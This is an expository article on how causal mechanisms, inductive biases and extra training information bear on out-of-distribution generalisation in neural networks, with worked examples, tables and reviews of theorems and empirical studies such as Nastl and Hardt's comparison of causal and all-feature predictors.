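# Inductive biases and causal mechanisms as routes to out-of-distribution generalisation in neural networks

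## Prediction under changed conditions, and what counts as a causal mechanism

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means performing well on data from a distribution other than the training distribution. Neural networks, which are functions with many weights that an algorithm tunes on examples, are often poor at it. A network may correctly classify nearly every held-back photograph from its own dataset, then fail on the same kinds of object in another country or against another background. One proposed remedy, from the study of cause and effect, is for the network to capture the process that generates the data, since it should then keep working when the circumstances around that process change. Some researchers have tried to achieve this by building assumptions about the process into the network, and others by supplying information that ordinary samples lack.

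In the usual example, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape. It then fails on a cow on a beach. *Generalization, geometry, and causality*, a textbook chapter from Gershman Lab, reproduces some of the wrong labels that real networks have given such pictures. The pasture is a spurious feature, meaning an input that predicts the target in training through a relation that can change between environments. An environment is a set of conditions under which people collect data, such as a particular country, hospital or season. Each environment has its own data distribution.

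### Ordinary training and the ways in which data change

Nearly all neural networks learn by some version of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), one of the two principles that Vapnik (1991), in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, set out for estimating functions from data. The learner pools its training examples and looks for the function with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

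In this formula $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $\ell$ is a penalty for the gap between the answer and the prediction. The procedure relies on the assumption that training and test examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from one fixed distribution. Under that assumption, the average loss on a large sample is close to the expected loss on new cases. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that, for i.i.d. data, some learning algorithms provably approach the lowest achievable error as the sample grows. These guarantees don't cover a second distribution. Goyal and Bengio (2020) argue in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* that anyone who drops the i.i.d. assumption must replace it with one about how the old and new distributions are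 related. Without such an assumption, we can't conclude anything about performance on the new distribution.

Statisticians classify distribution shifts by which part of the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ changes. In covariate shift, the input distribution $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. In label shift, the label frequencies $P(Y)$ change while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same, as when an epidemic makes a disease more common without altering its symptoms. In concept shift, $P(Y\mid X)$ changes, so the same input now has a different correct label.

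Papers use the term "concept shift" differently, which can mislead readers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance* reserves it for cases where $P(X)$ stays the same, while the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies it to classes that first appear at test time.

Test inputs may lie outside the range of the training inputs, or combine familiar elements in an unfamiliar way, like the cow on the beach. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual definition of concept shift fails when training and test inputs cover different regions. Where the training distribution has no probability, $P(Y\mid X)$ is undefined, so there is nothing to compare the test relation with. For the same reason, even a perfect fit to the training distribution does not determine the correct predictions there. Chen and Xia replace the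 definition with one based on optimal transport, a way of matching the points of one distribution to those of another at the least total cost.

### Structural causal models, mechanisms and interventions

A causal account aims to explain why a distribution shifted, whereas the classification by $P(X)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$ only describes what changed. Schölkopf and colleagues recall that the number of storks in a European country is a reasonable predictor of its birth rate. A statistical model could use this correlation as long as conditions stay the same, but nobody would expect importing storks to raise the birth rate.

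A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and noise:

$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i,\,U_i)$$

$\mathrm{PA}_i$ stands for the direct causes of $X_i$ (its "parents" in the graph that has an arrow from each cause to each of its effects), and $U_i$ stands for unexplained influences, which the model assumes are independent across variables. The sign $:=$ gives the equation a direction. One could rearrange the equation to solve for a cause in terms of its effect, but the result would not describe how the cause gets its value. Each such directed equation is a causal mechanism.

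An intervention replaces one or more mechanisms from outside the system. A hard intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, which cuts it off from its causes. A soft intervention changes the function or the noise and may leave some influence of the causes in place. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain, because it replaces the umbrella equation and leaves the rain equation unchanged. Interventions need not be deliberate. Schölkopf and colleagues treat a change of place, time or measuring device as an intervention on some of the mechanisms, so each environment corresponds to a modified version of the same model.

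This would be of little use if every change of environment changed every equation. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore assume that changing one mechanism does not change the others, and that knowing one mechanism gives no information about the others. They call this the independent causal mechanisms principle. From its first part they derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that small changes of distribution usually come from changes to a few mechanisms.

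Their example is a dataset of weather stations that records altitude $A$ and average temperature $T$. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, so their joint distributions of $A$ and $T$ differ. Altitude lowers temperature through nearly the same physics in both countries, so $P(T\mid A)$ should carry over from one to the other. If the same data were instead described by $P(T)$ and $P(A\mid T)$, both parts would differ between the countries.

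The hypothesis can hold only for suitable variables. Moving a camera changes one mechanism but may change every pixel, so a network that receives pixels cannot identify the changed mechanism simply by looking for a few altered inputs. The hypothesis is also a claim about what usually happens, since a war or a financial crisis could plausibly alter many mechanisms of an economy at once.

### A worked example

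The trade-off between causal and ordinary prediction appears even in a model with three variables, such as the following one from Arjovsky and colleagues, with specific numbers filled in. All the noise terms are Gaussian with mean zero.

$$X_1 := N_1,\qquad Y := X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2 := Y+N_2$$

$N_1$ and $N_Y$ each have variance 4, and $N_2$ has variance 1. For example, $X_1$ could be a patient's exposure to a virus, $Y$ the severity of the illness, and $X_2$ the reading of a laboratory instrument that measures severity. The task is to predict $Y$ from its cause $X_1$ and its effect $X_2$.

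Given $X_1$ alone, the best guess for $Y$ is $X_1$, with error variance 4. The instrument offers a second guess, $X_2$, with error variance 1. The best combination weights each guess by the inverse of its variance, here 1/4 and 1, and dividing both by their sum of 1.25 gives

$$\hat Y = 0.2\,X_1+0.8\,X_2,$$

with mean squared error 1/1.25 = 0.8. The predictor from the cause alone, $\hat Y = X_1$, has error 4. ERM, with enough data, picks the first. The preference grows with the quality of the instrument: as Gershman Lab's chapter shows for the general formula, the weight on the cause falls to zero when the noise in the effect does.

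Now the instrument breaks and returns random readings, independent of everything else, with variance 9. Since $X_2$ had variance 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 before, its readings taken on their own look exactly as they always did. The error of the two-input predictor becomes

$$Y-0.2X_1-0.8X_2 \;=\; 0.8X_1+N_Y-0.8X_2,$$

whose variance is 0.64·4 + 4 + 0.64·9 = 12.32. That is worse than ignoring both inputs and always predicting zero, which has error 8. The predictor from $X_1$ still has error 4.

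Whether a concept shift has occurred depends in part on the choice of inputs. This change is a concept shift for someone who predicts $Y$ from both inputs, because the expected $Y$ given $X_1$ and $X_2$ was $0.2X_1+0.8X_2$ and is now $X_1$. There is no concept shift for someone who uses only $X_1$, because the relation between $X_1$ and $Y$ is invariant, meaning that it is the same in both environments.

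Other interventions on the same model give other verdicts. The table keeps both predictors as they were in training and works out their errors.

| What changes | Error using $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Error using $X_1$ only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 4 |
| Variance of $X_1$ rises from 4 to 100 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Noise variance in $X_2$ rises from 1 to 6 | 4 | 4 |
| $X_2$ becomes independent noise of variance 9 | 12.32 | 4 |
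| $X_2$ is stuck at 10 | 70.56 | 4 |
| $Y := 2X_1+N_Y$ replaces the mechanism of $Y$ | 0.96 | 8 |

The causal predictor is safer when something interferes with $X_2$, but worse when nothing does. Fixing $X_2$ at a large enough value can push the other predictor's error above any bound. However, the instrument's noise has to grow sixfold before the two predictors have equal error. If the instrument works for most patients and gives random readings for the rest, the causal predictor has the lower average error only when the instrument fails for more than about 28 per cent of patients. The causal predictor does badly in the last row, where the mechanism of the target itself changes. Its error doubles, while the instrument, which still tracks severity, keeps the other predictor's error down.

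In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) state the general result for linear models, that the causal coefficients minimise the worst-case squared error over arbitrarily strong interventions on any variables other than $Y$. On the training distribution, these coefficients usually do worse than ordinary least squares, sometimes by a large margin. Rothenhäusler and colleagues add that real perturbations are seldom arbitrarily strong, so the full guarantee is too conservative for many purposes. They propose a method that protects against shifts up to a chosen size.

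Restricting a predictor to causal features can reduce accuracy outside toy models too. For each of a set of prediction tasks, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared predictors that used every available feature with predictors that used only the features selected as causes of the target. The all-feature predictors were more accurate in every case, in both the original and the new environment. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), a reply, offers two explanations: many non-causal features kept a stable relation to the target, and several of the supposedly causal ones underwent concept shift. These correspond roughly to the second and last rows of the table. The reply is right that the experiment does not refute the theory, which gives no guarantee under such conditions. But this is also a substantial concession, because the conditions occurred in the data and were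 not designed to make causal prediction fail.

### Assumptions in the learner and information in the data

If a shift would break the correlation between the spurious feature and the label, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on pooled samples will not reveal this, so the information has to come from another source.

Out-of-distribution generalisation can come from an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one of several solutions that fit the training data equally well. Every learner has such a bias. Goyal and Bengio cite the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no learning algorithm is best for all problems, and any that generalises well on some distributions does worse on others. A bias may come from the loss function or the optimisation procedure. When designers build it into the network's structure, it is an architectural prior, such as separate modules for separate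 mechanisms, or a limited attention window that stops the network from using distant inputs. The most familiar example is the convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so it can recognise a pattern it learned in one corner anywhere else in the image.

A mild preference can decide between predictors that fit the training data equally well. For example, a network that classifies cows by shape and one that classifies them by grass may both have almost no training error. In the virus example, however, the causal predictor has five times the training error of its rival, so a learner will choose it only under a constraint strong enough to override the data, such as one that forbids the use of $X_2$.

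The other source is training information beyond pooled input-output samples. Environment labels are the easiest kind to obtain. In a second hospital where $N_1$ and $N_Y$ both have variance 9, a regression on both inputs would yield the weights 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, while a regression on $X_1$ alone would yield the weight 1 in both hospitals. Keeping the two datasets separate therefore shows which relation changed. Invariant risk minimisation, a training method proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, uses such differences, which pooling the data erases. They note that this happened with MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Its makers shuffled the writers together, which made the training and test sets more alike but removed the evidence of what stays stable across writers.

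Other kinds of evidence are harder to collect. An experimenter can intervene, for example by disconnecting the instrument for some patients. Paired observations show the same scene before and after a change, and explanations mark which part of an input justifies its label.

The line between the two sources is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Goyal and Bengio describe built-in priors as "training data in disguise", and they list several ways to make a network's output independent of an object's position: using convolutions with pooling, averaging the predictions over shifted copies of the input, or adding shifted copies to the training set. The last method, data augmentation, adds examples without any new observations. These examples encode the designer's belief that position does not affect the label.

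Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, show that if a transformation of the inputs leaves the true outcome function's value unchanged, augmenting with it produces the same distribution as a soft intervention on the mechanism that generates the inputs. The designer needs prior knowledge of such symmetries, for example that a rotated cat is still a cat. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (2020) sets a related condition for images whose hidden features vary with the environment. Altering the finished image must have the same result as intervening on those features and then generating the image. Determining whether an alteration meets this condition requires knowledge of the causal process that the images alone do not provide.

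In the running example, a designer could shuffle the $X_2$ values among the patients, leaving $X_1$ and $Y$ unchanged. Least squares on the shuffled data returns the causal predictor, with weights 1 and 0. Shuffling for only half of the patients gives weights of 0.875 and 0.25. That predictor has error 2.38 with a working instrument and 4.63 with a broken one, a compromise similar to that of anchor regression. The quality of the augmented data depends on whether the designer's causal belief is correct. A designer who confused cause and effect would shuffle $X_1$ instead. The learner would then put all its weight on the instrument, and its error after the breakdown would be about 15.1, worse than that of plain ERM.

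### The argument in three steps

Schölkopf and colleagues, and Goyal and Bengio, each defend a version of the case for causal methods.

1. A predictor that performs well under a broad range of shifts has to capture the causal mechanisms behind the data.
2. Ordinary samples, however many, do not determine those mechanisms.
3. So inductive biases or extra training information must determine them.

The virus example supports a modest form of the first step. Among linear predictors, only one that gives $X_2$ no weight keeps its error bounded when $X_2$ can take any value. One theorem makes a much stronger claim, that sufficiently robust agents must have learned a causal model of their surroundings. Both claims depend on how broad the range of conditions is, since a hospital whose instrument never fails has no reason to ignore $X_2$ and accept an error of 4 when 0.8 is available.

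The second step uses a model with both arrows reversed, so that $X_2$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_1$. With suitable coefficients, it generates the same distribution over the three variables as the original model. No number of samples can then distinguish the two, even though they give different predictions for what happens when the instrument breaks. The missing property is identifiability, which holds when unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, leave only one answer. Impossibility results show that the same problem arises for hidden causes that a network has to extract from raw inputs.

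The third step follows if the first two hold, but it does not specify which of the two sources is needed, how much of it, or whether one can replace the other. It also depends on what counts as an ordinary sample. A very large and varied training set mixes many environments, labelled or not, and may include records of interventions, so a developer who trains on it might get the missing information without seeking it. Schölkopf and colleagues consider this possibility but reply that nobody can test in advance whether the data are diverse enough, so the error under an unseen shift may still be arbitrarily large.

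## Whether performing well under new conditions requires a causal model

A predictor can perform well under one particular shift without capturing any mechanism. In the virus example, the instrument's breakdown would not affect a network that never received its reading, whatever the network had learned about the illness. An argument that good performance requires a causal model therefore has to consider many shifts at once. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that agents must learn a causal model if they are to perform well under every shift in a very large family. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt) tested real datasets, where each task involves one naturally occurring change of environment, and found no advantage in restricting a predictor's inputs to causes of the target.

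### An agent that copes with every shift

The theorem concerns an agent that makes a single decision. Its environment consists of variables that influence one another through causal mechanisms. The agent observes some of these variables, makes a decision $D$ and receives a utility $U$, which is a known function of the decision and some of the variables. The agent's policy, $\pi$, maps its observations to its decision. In classification, for example, the decision is the predicted label and the utility is the negative of the loss.

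The shifts are local interventions and mixtures of them. A local intervention applies a fixed function to a variable's value, and that function does not depend on any other variable. It might set the variable to a constant, add 3 to it, or turn every yes into a no. Richens and Everitt restrict themselves to these because specifying other interventions requires already knowing something about the causal graph. For example, an intervention can make $Y$ depend on $X$ only if $Y$ does not already cause $X$. A mixture applies one local intervention with probability $q$ and another with probability $1-q$.

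For each shift $\sigma$, the agent returns a policy $\pi_\sigma$. Its regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of that of the best policy for the shift, $\pi^*_\sigma$. The theorem assumes that a bound $\delta$ on the regret holds throughout the family:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U]-\delta\qquad\text{for every shift }\sigma$$

Richens and Everitt tell the agent which shift has occurred but do not let it retrain. They compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment, and who must make good decisions there without experimenting first. Knowing the shift can only make the task easier, so an agent that is not told what has changed needs at least the same knowledge.

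When $\delta=0$, the policies together determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that influence the utility, including those the agent never observes. The exceptions require exact coincidences. In one, a variable affects only the variance of an outcome while the expected utility depends only on the outcome's mean, so the agent's behaviour cannot reveal that variable. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a causal model is enough to work out a good policy for every shift. If the model has small errors, the policy's regret grows in proportion to them.

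The theorem also assumes that the decision does not influence the variables that determine its utility, and that no single policy is optimal under every distribution. Without the second assumption, the agent could use the same policy everywhere and would not need to know anything about the world.

### Recovering the model from the agent's decisions

The proof gives a procedure for recovering the causal model from the agent's behaviour. In an invented example, a clinician has to predict whether a patient is ill without examining the patient. A correct prediction has utility 1 and a wrong one 0. Of the patients exposed to a virus, 70 per cent fall ill, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Overall, 30 per cent of patients are exposed. The clinician always makes the prediction most likely to be correct. An observer who knows none of these numbers may describe any shift to the clinician and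 see what the clinician predicts.

1. The observer proposes a shift in which everyone is exposed, and the clinician predicts illness. The observer then proposes one in which everyone is exposed but healthy, and the clinician predicts health. In a mixture that applies the first shift with probability $q$, the chance of illness is $0.7q$. The clinician's prediction changes where this passes one half, at $q=0.714$. If the unknown risk is $p$, the change comes at $q=1/(2p)$, so the observer can calculate that $p=0.7$.
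2. The observer repeats this with a shift in which nobody is exposed, now mixing it with one in which everyone is ill. The chance of illness is $1-0.8q$, and the prediction changes at $q=0.625$, which corresponds to a risk of 0.2. Since 0.7 and 0.2 differ, exposure must be a cause of illness.
3. The observer leaves exposure as it is and again mixes in forced illness. The prediction changes at $q=0.769$, which means that 35 per cent of all patients fall ill. Given the two risks, the share of exposed patients must be $(0.35-0.2)/(0.7-0.2)=0.3$.

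The general proof works backwards in the same way. It starts with the variables that directly affect the utility, recovers their mechanisms, and then moves on to their causes. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains intuitively why an agent must account for how the utility's causes work, and how the causes of those causes work, if it can keep the utility high under all sorts of disturbances.

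Real agents are not optimal. If the clinician may incur a regret of up to 0.05, the first prediction can change at any $q$ from 0.679 to 0.75, and the observer's estimate of the 0.7 risk can lie between 0.67 and 0.74. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow linearly with the regret when the regret is small. The recovered graph omits weak causes. If exposure raised the risk only from 68 to 70 per cent, the ranges of estimates would overlap, and the observer could not tell whether exposure mattered. The arrows that the graph does contain are all real. If the regret bound is so large that even random decisions would satisfy it, the result is uninformative.

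The theorem holds for any architecture and training method because it uses only the agent's decisions. For the same reason, it doesn't show that a network stores a causal graph in a recognisable form or reasons with one. The agent's policies contain information about the causal graph, and an observer who knows the utility function and the list of variables can extract it with enough queries.

### How much the assumptions demand

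The family of shifts covers interventions on every variable that influences the utility, and mixtures of these interventions can produce any joint distribution over those variables. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a smaller family still have to learn part of the causal model, but they do not prove how much. Even the full family leaves out some shifts that occur in practice, such as the appearance of a new variable or a change in how cases are selected for the data.

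Low regret also differs from low worst-case error. The causal predictor in the virus example is the safest linear choice in the worst case, yet its regret is large whenever the instrument works. An agent with low regret must use the instrument while it works and ignore it once it breaks. No fixed function of the inputs can do this when a broken instrument's readings look like those of a working one. The theorem therefore concerns agents that adapt to each shift, whereas much of the research on OOD generalisation is about finding one predictor to use everywhere.

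An agent that adapts without being told what has changed has to infer it, and the new data may fit more than one explanation. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, give the example of a fair coin that begins to land heads three quarters of the time. Someone could be turning half of the tails into heads, or turning all of the tails into heads and half of the original heads into tails. If the original result depended on an earlier cause, these two shifts would lead to opposite predictions about which cases are now more likely to come up heads. Ceriscioli and Mohan show that a planner can keep a probability for each possible shift, update it with each observation, and still use standard planning methods. However, their planner is given the causal model in advance.

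The assumption that decisions leave the world unchanged fits a classifier, whose label does not change the picture, but not most robots. A self-driving car, for example, affects which lanes are free and so how other drivers behave (*Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, 2025). Ceriscioli and Mohan (*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, 2025) prove that the conclusion still holds when decisions affect the world, and they apply it to settings with several agents and to sequences of decisions under partial information. This removes what seemed the most serious restriction for agents that act, but the result still requires robustness to a large family of shifts.

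### General agents in an unchanging world

A later theorem sounds similar but has little bearing on distribution shift. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can achieve many goals in a single world whose rules never change. The agent sees the full state $s$ of this world, takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving any such goal must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. An estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of each transition probability can then be computed from the policy alone, with an error of at most

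$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to 201 sub-goals, its policy determines a transition probability of 0.5 to within about 0.07. The probability is estimated by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible sub-goals and noting which one it pursues, since a competent agent pursues the one that is likelier to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent whose goals concern only the next state gives no useful bound on the probabilities, even if the agent is optimal.

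The 2024 theorem varies the mechanisms under a fixed goal, whereas the 2025 theorem varies only the goals. The model recovered in the 2025 theorem predicts the results of the agent's own actions under the present rules. It need not separate the world's mechanisms, so it may not predict what happens when something other than the agent alters one of them. A network could therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions and still fail after a shift.

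### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt asked whether causal features help with the changes found in ordinary datasets. They used 14 classification tasks from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data with natural shifts, and two from earlier work. The tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The columns have plain meanings, such as age or schooling, so they could consult published research and a medical practitioner about how each feature relates to the target.

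They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and the reverse is hard to argue. A wider "arguably causal" set also included features that plausibly affect the target and features where influence may run both ways. They called features that the target almost certainly affects "anti-causal". In the diabetes task, where environments correspond to racial groups, the causal features are education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity is arguably causal because it contributes to diabetes, but insulin treatment can also add weight. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal. The causal sets were often small, with 4 of 25 features for diabetes, 8 of 54 for voting and 5 of 7,491 for hospital mortality.

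For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained tree ensembles, neural networks and several methods designed for robustness. They tuned each method only on data from the training environments, then tested it in a new one. Predictors that used all features outperformed those that used only causal features in all 16 tasks, and predictors that used the arguably causal features came in between. The all-feature predictors also lost less accuracy in the move to the new environment, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that causal features trade some accuracy for stability. Where Nastl and Hardt had identified anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment.

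Algorithms that search for causes automatically either failed to run or chose features that performed no better than the arguably causal set. Moving single features between categories did not change the results either.

Some of the gap may arise because a strict selection probably omits real causes, which would increase error even without a shift. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) ran 3,450 synthetic tasks in which training and test data came from the same distribution. They studied the Markov boundary, which consists of the target's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. Once these are known, the remaining features add no information about the target. Restricting a neural network to the true boundary cut its median error by 24 per cent, but when causal discovery algorithms had to estimate the boundary, the restricted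 predictors rarely beat those with all features. Leaving out a relevant feature increased error more than including an irrelevant one, because more data reduces the error from a redundant input but cannot replace a missing one. Anyone unsure which features are causes therefore has a reason to keep too many, even if they expect no shift.

### Mislabelled causes and hidden ones

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* objects that several of the supposedly causal features underwent concept shift. Its evidence comes from three datasets with especially large gaps between the two kinds of predictor. In the income task, place of birth and race are labelled causal, yet their relation to income changes considerably between environments. The same happens with age and two measures of disability in a task about public health insurance. Either the labels are wrong, or unmeasured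 variables influence both the features and the target.

The reply includes a synthetic test. It generates the target as

$$y = a\,x + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r}+\text{noise}$$

Here $x$ is the causal feature, $\mathbf{r}$ holds the non-causal ones, and $s=1$ in training. The predictor with all features does better if $s$ stays at 1, but the one that uses only $x$ does better if $s$ becomes $-1$, which reverses the relation between $\mathbf{r}$ and $y$. The test confirms the logic, but a complete reversal is a severe shift. When $x$ and $\mathbf{r}$ are independent, the extra squared error is proportional to $(1-s)^2$ with all features and to $s^2$ with $x$ alone, so the causal predictor does better only if the relation between $\mathbf{r}$ and $y$ loses more than half its training strength. The equation is also an odd model of causation, since it puts the supposedly non-causal features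 among the inputs that generate $y$.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) examine hidden confounders in *When Shift Happens*. A hidden confounder is an unobserved variable that affects both the features and the target. If its distribution differs between environments, the relation between features and target can differ too, even though every mechanism stays the same. The true causes among the observed features then no longer predict the target in the same way across environments.

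An invented example shows how far this can go. Let $H$ be the severity of a hospital's cases, which nobody records, $X$ the dose of a drug and $Y$ the patient's recovery, all measured from their averages:

$$X := H+N_X,\qquad Y := X-2H+N_Y$$

The noise terms have variance 1. Sicker patients get more of the drug and recover less, although the drug helps everyone. The training data come in equal parts from a hospital with mild cases ($H=-3$) and one with severe cases ($H=3$). In each hospital, recovery rises with the dose with slope 1, but in the pooled data the slope is $-0.8$. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. A nurse's score $W$ also records severity, with noise of variance 0.01, but does not influence recovery. The table gives each predictor's mean squared error in a hospital with still more severe cases ($H=6$), and in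 the original severe-case hospital after it raises every dose by 10.

| Predictor | More severe cases | Every dose raised by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Dose only, pooled slope of −0.8 | 5.7 | 307 |
| Dose only, causal slope of 1 | 145 | 37 |
| Dose and nurse's score | 1.04 | 1.08 |

When the mix of patients changes, the predictor with the correct causal effect is by far the worst, because it ignores what can be inferred about a patient from a high dose. That predictor does beat the pooled slope when someone intervenes on the dose. Adding the non-causal score gives the best result in both cases, because the score is a proxy for the missing cause. Reddy and colleagues propose this explanation for why extra features help in Nastl and Hardt's tasks. They also prove that such a proxy can reduce concept shift even though its distribution varies between environments. The advantage depends on the score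 continuing to track the missing cause, and on how noisy it is. If its noise had variance 1, the regression would give the dose a weight of only 0.05 instead of 0.98.

In *When Shifts Happen*, the version of this work presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues compared Nastl and Hardt's three sets of features under five training methods. XGB is a tree ensemble and MLP is a plain neural network. GDRO minimises the loss of the worst-off group, while IRM and VREX look for predictors that work equally well in every training environment. The table shows percentage accuracy in new environments.

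| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGB | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| MLP | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| GDRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREX | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

The strict causal selection does worst with every method, which agrees with the original study. The difference between the other two columns is less clear. The arguably causal features are ahead for three of the five methods, but only by about a percentage point or less, and the figures have no error bars. Discarding the least plausible causes seems to do little harm, but keeping only the certain ones hurts performance. XGB and MLP also do better here than the two invariance methods, as ERM often does on image benchmarks.

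### Broad and narrow families of shifts

Nastl and Hardt's results are consistent with the theorem, because having a causal model is different from using only causal features. A causal model also includes the target's effects and the conditions under which those effects are informative. A doctor who fully understood the virus example and knew that the instrument was working would use its reading. The kind of agent Richens and Everitt describe would probably also use most of the features in Nastl and Hardt's tasks, since many of those features kept a stable relation to the target. The experiments count against the narrower advice to discard features that do not cause the target. That advice comes from minimising the worst-case error over unlimited interventions on the features.

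The size of the shift also matters. In their synthetic experiments, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features give the best accuracy in a new environment only when the shift is strong, as in the virus example. For most features, a move from one racial group or region to another seems to be a milder shift. It also tends to alter several relations slightly, including those between the target and its supposed causes, and the guarantee for causal predictors does not cover changes in those relations.

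The first premise of the argument for causal methods therefore holds for a broad family of shifts but lacks support for a narrow one. An agent that must do nearly as well as possible after almost any intervention needs a causal model. A network that only has to work on survey respondents similar to those it was trained on apparently does not, and forcing it to use causes alone will usually make it perform worse. No theorem establishes how much causal knowledge a family of intermediate size requires. Nastl and Hardt put the burden of proof on those who recommend causal methods, who would have to produce real datasets on which these methods perform better. That is reasonable for tabular prediction but less so where people will act on the system being predicted, as when a hospital changes its doses, because data collected before the change cannot contain the resulting shift.

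The theorem also constrains training. Richens and Everitt point out that an algorithm can learn low-regret policies for every shift in the broad family only if its training data are sufficient to identify the causal model.

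## Why ordinary training data do not settle which mechanism is at work

Reversing both arrows in the virus example can leave its data unchanged, and the same ambiguity arises with only two variables. Suppose that $X$ causes $Y$:

$$X := N_X,\qquad Y := X+N_Y$$

Both noise terms are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1. Call this the forward model. In the reverse model, $Y$ causes $X$:

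$$Y := M_Y,\qquad X := \tfrac12 Y+M_X$$

Here $M_Y$ has variance 2 and $M_X$ has variance 1/2. In both models, $X$ has variance 1, $Y$ has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. Together with the zero means, these values determine a Gaussian distribution, so the two models produce data with the same distribution.

The forward and reverse models predict different results when someone intervenes on $X$. Setting $X$ to 3 changes the mean of $Y$ to 3 in the forward model but leaves it at 0 in the reverse model, where $X$ is only an effect of $Y$. A hidden common cause $H$ adds further possibilities. Suppose $H$ has variance 3/4, $X$ equals $H$ plus noise of variance 1/4, and $Y$ equals $-X/2+2H$ plus noise of variance 1/4. The data look the same as in the other two models, but setting $X$ to 3 lowers the mean of $Y$ to $-3/2$.

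| Model | Mean of $Y$ when $X$ happens to be 3 | Mean of $Y$ after someone sets $X$ to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 3 | 3 |
| Reverse | 3 | 0 |
| Hidden common cause | 3 | −1.5 |

Increasing the sample from a thousand to a million reduces the standard error of the estimated slope of $Y$ on $X$ from about 0.03 to 0.001, but no amount of data favours one row of the table over another. A larger network wouldn't help either, because the best prediction of $Y$ from $X$ is $\hat Y=X$ in all three models, and a single weight can represent it. Whether this predictor still works after an intervention on $X$ depends on which model is true, and neither the training data nor the weights reveal that.

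### The causal hierarchy theorem

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about a system into three layers, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns the distribution of passively collected data, and doing concerns the distributions that result from interventions. Imagining concerns counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

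An example with two coins shows the gaps between the layers. Suppose $X$ is a fair coin and $Y$ is a second coin that matches it 80 per cent of the time. If $X$ causes $Y$, setting $X$ to 1 makes $Y$ equal 1 with probability 0.8. If $Y$ causes $X$, that probability stays at 0.5.

An experiment would settle the causal direction, but even unlimited experiments would leave some counterfactuals undetermined. Suppose that under one mechanism, $Y$ copies $X$ in 80 per cent of cases and inverts it in the rest. Under a second, $Y$ copies $X$ in 60 per cent of cases, is fixed at 0 in 20 per cent and is fixed at 1 in 20 per cent. Every intervention gives the same distribution of results under both mechanisms. But if $X$ was 1 and $Y$ was 0, the first mechanism implies that $Y$ would have been 1 had $X$ been 0, while the second implies that $Y$ would still have been 0.

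The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and others published in 2020, establishes that such gaps are the rule. A layer collapses to a lower one for a given structural causal model if every model that agrees with the given model on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher one. The theorem states that this happens only for a set of models of measure zero. Roughly, if a structural causal model is drawn at random, the probability that its observational data determine the effects of its interventions is zero.

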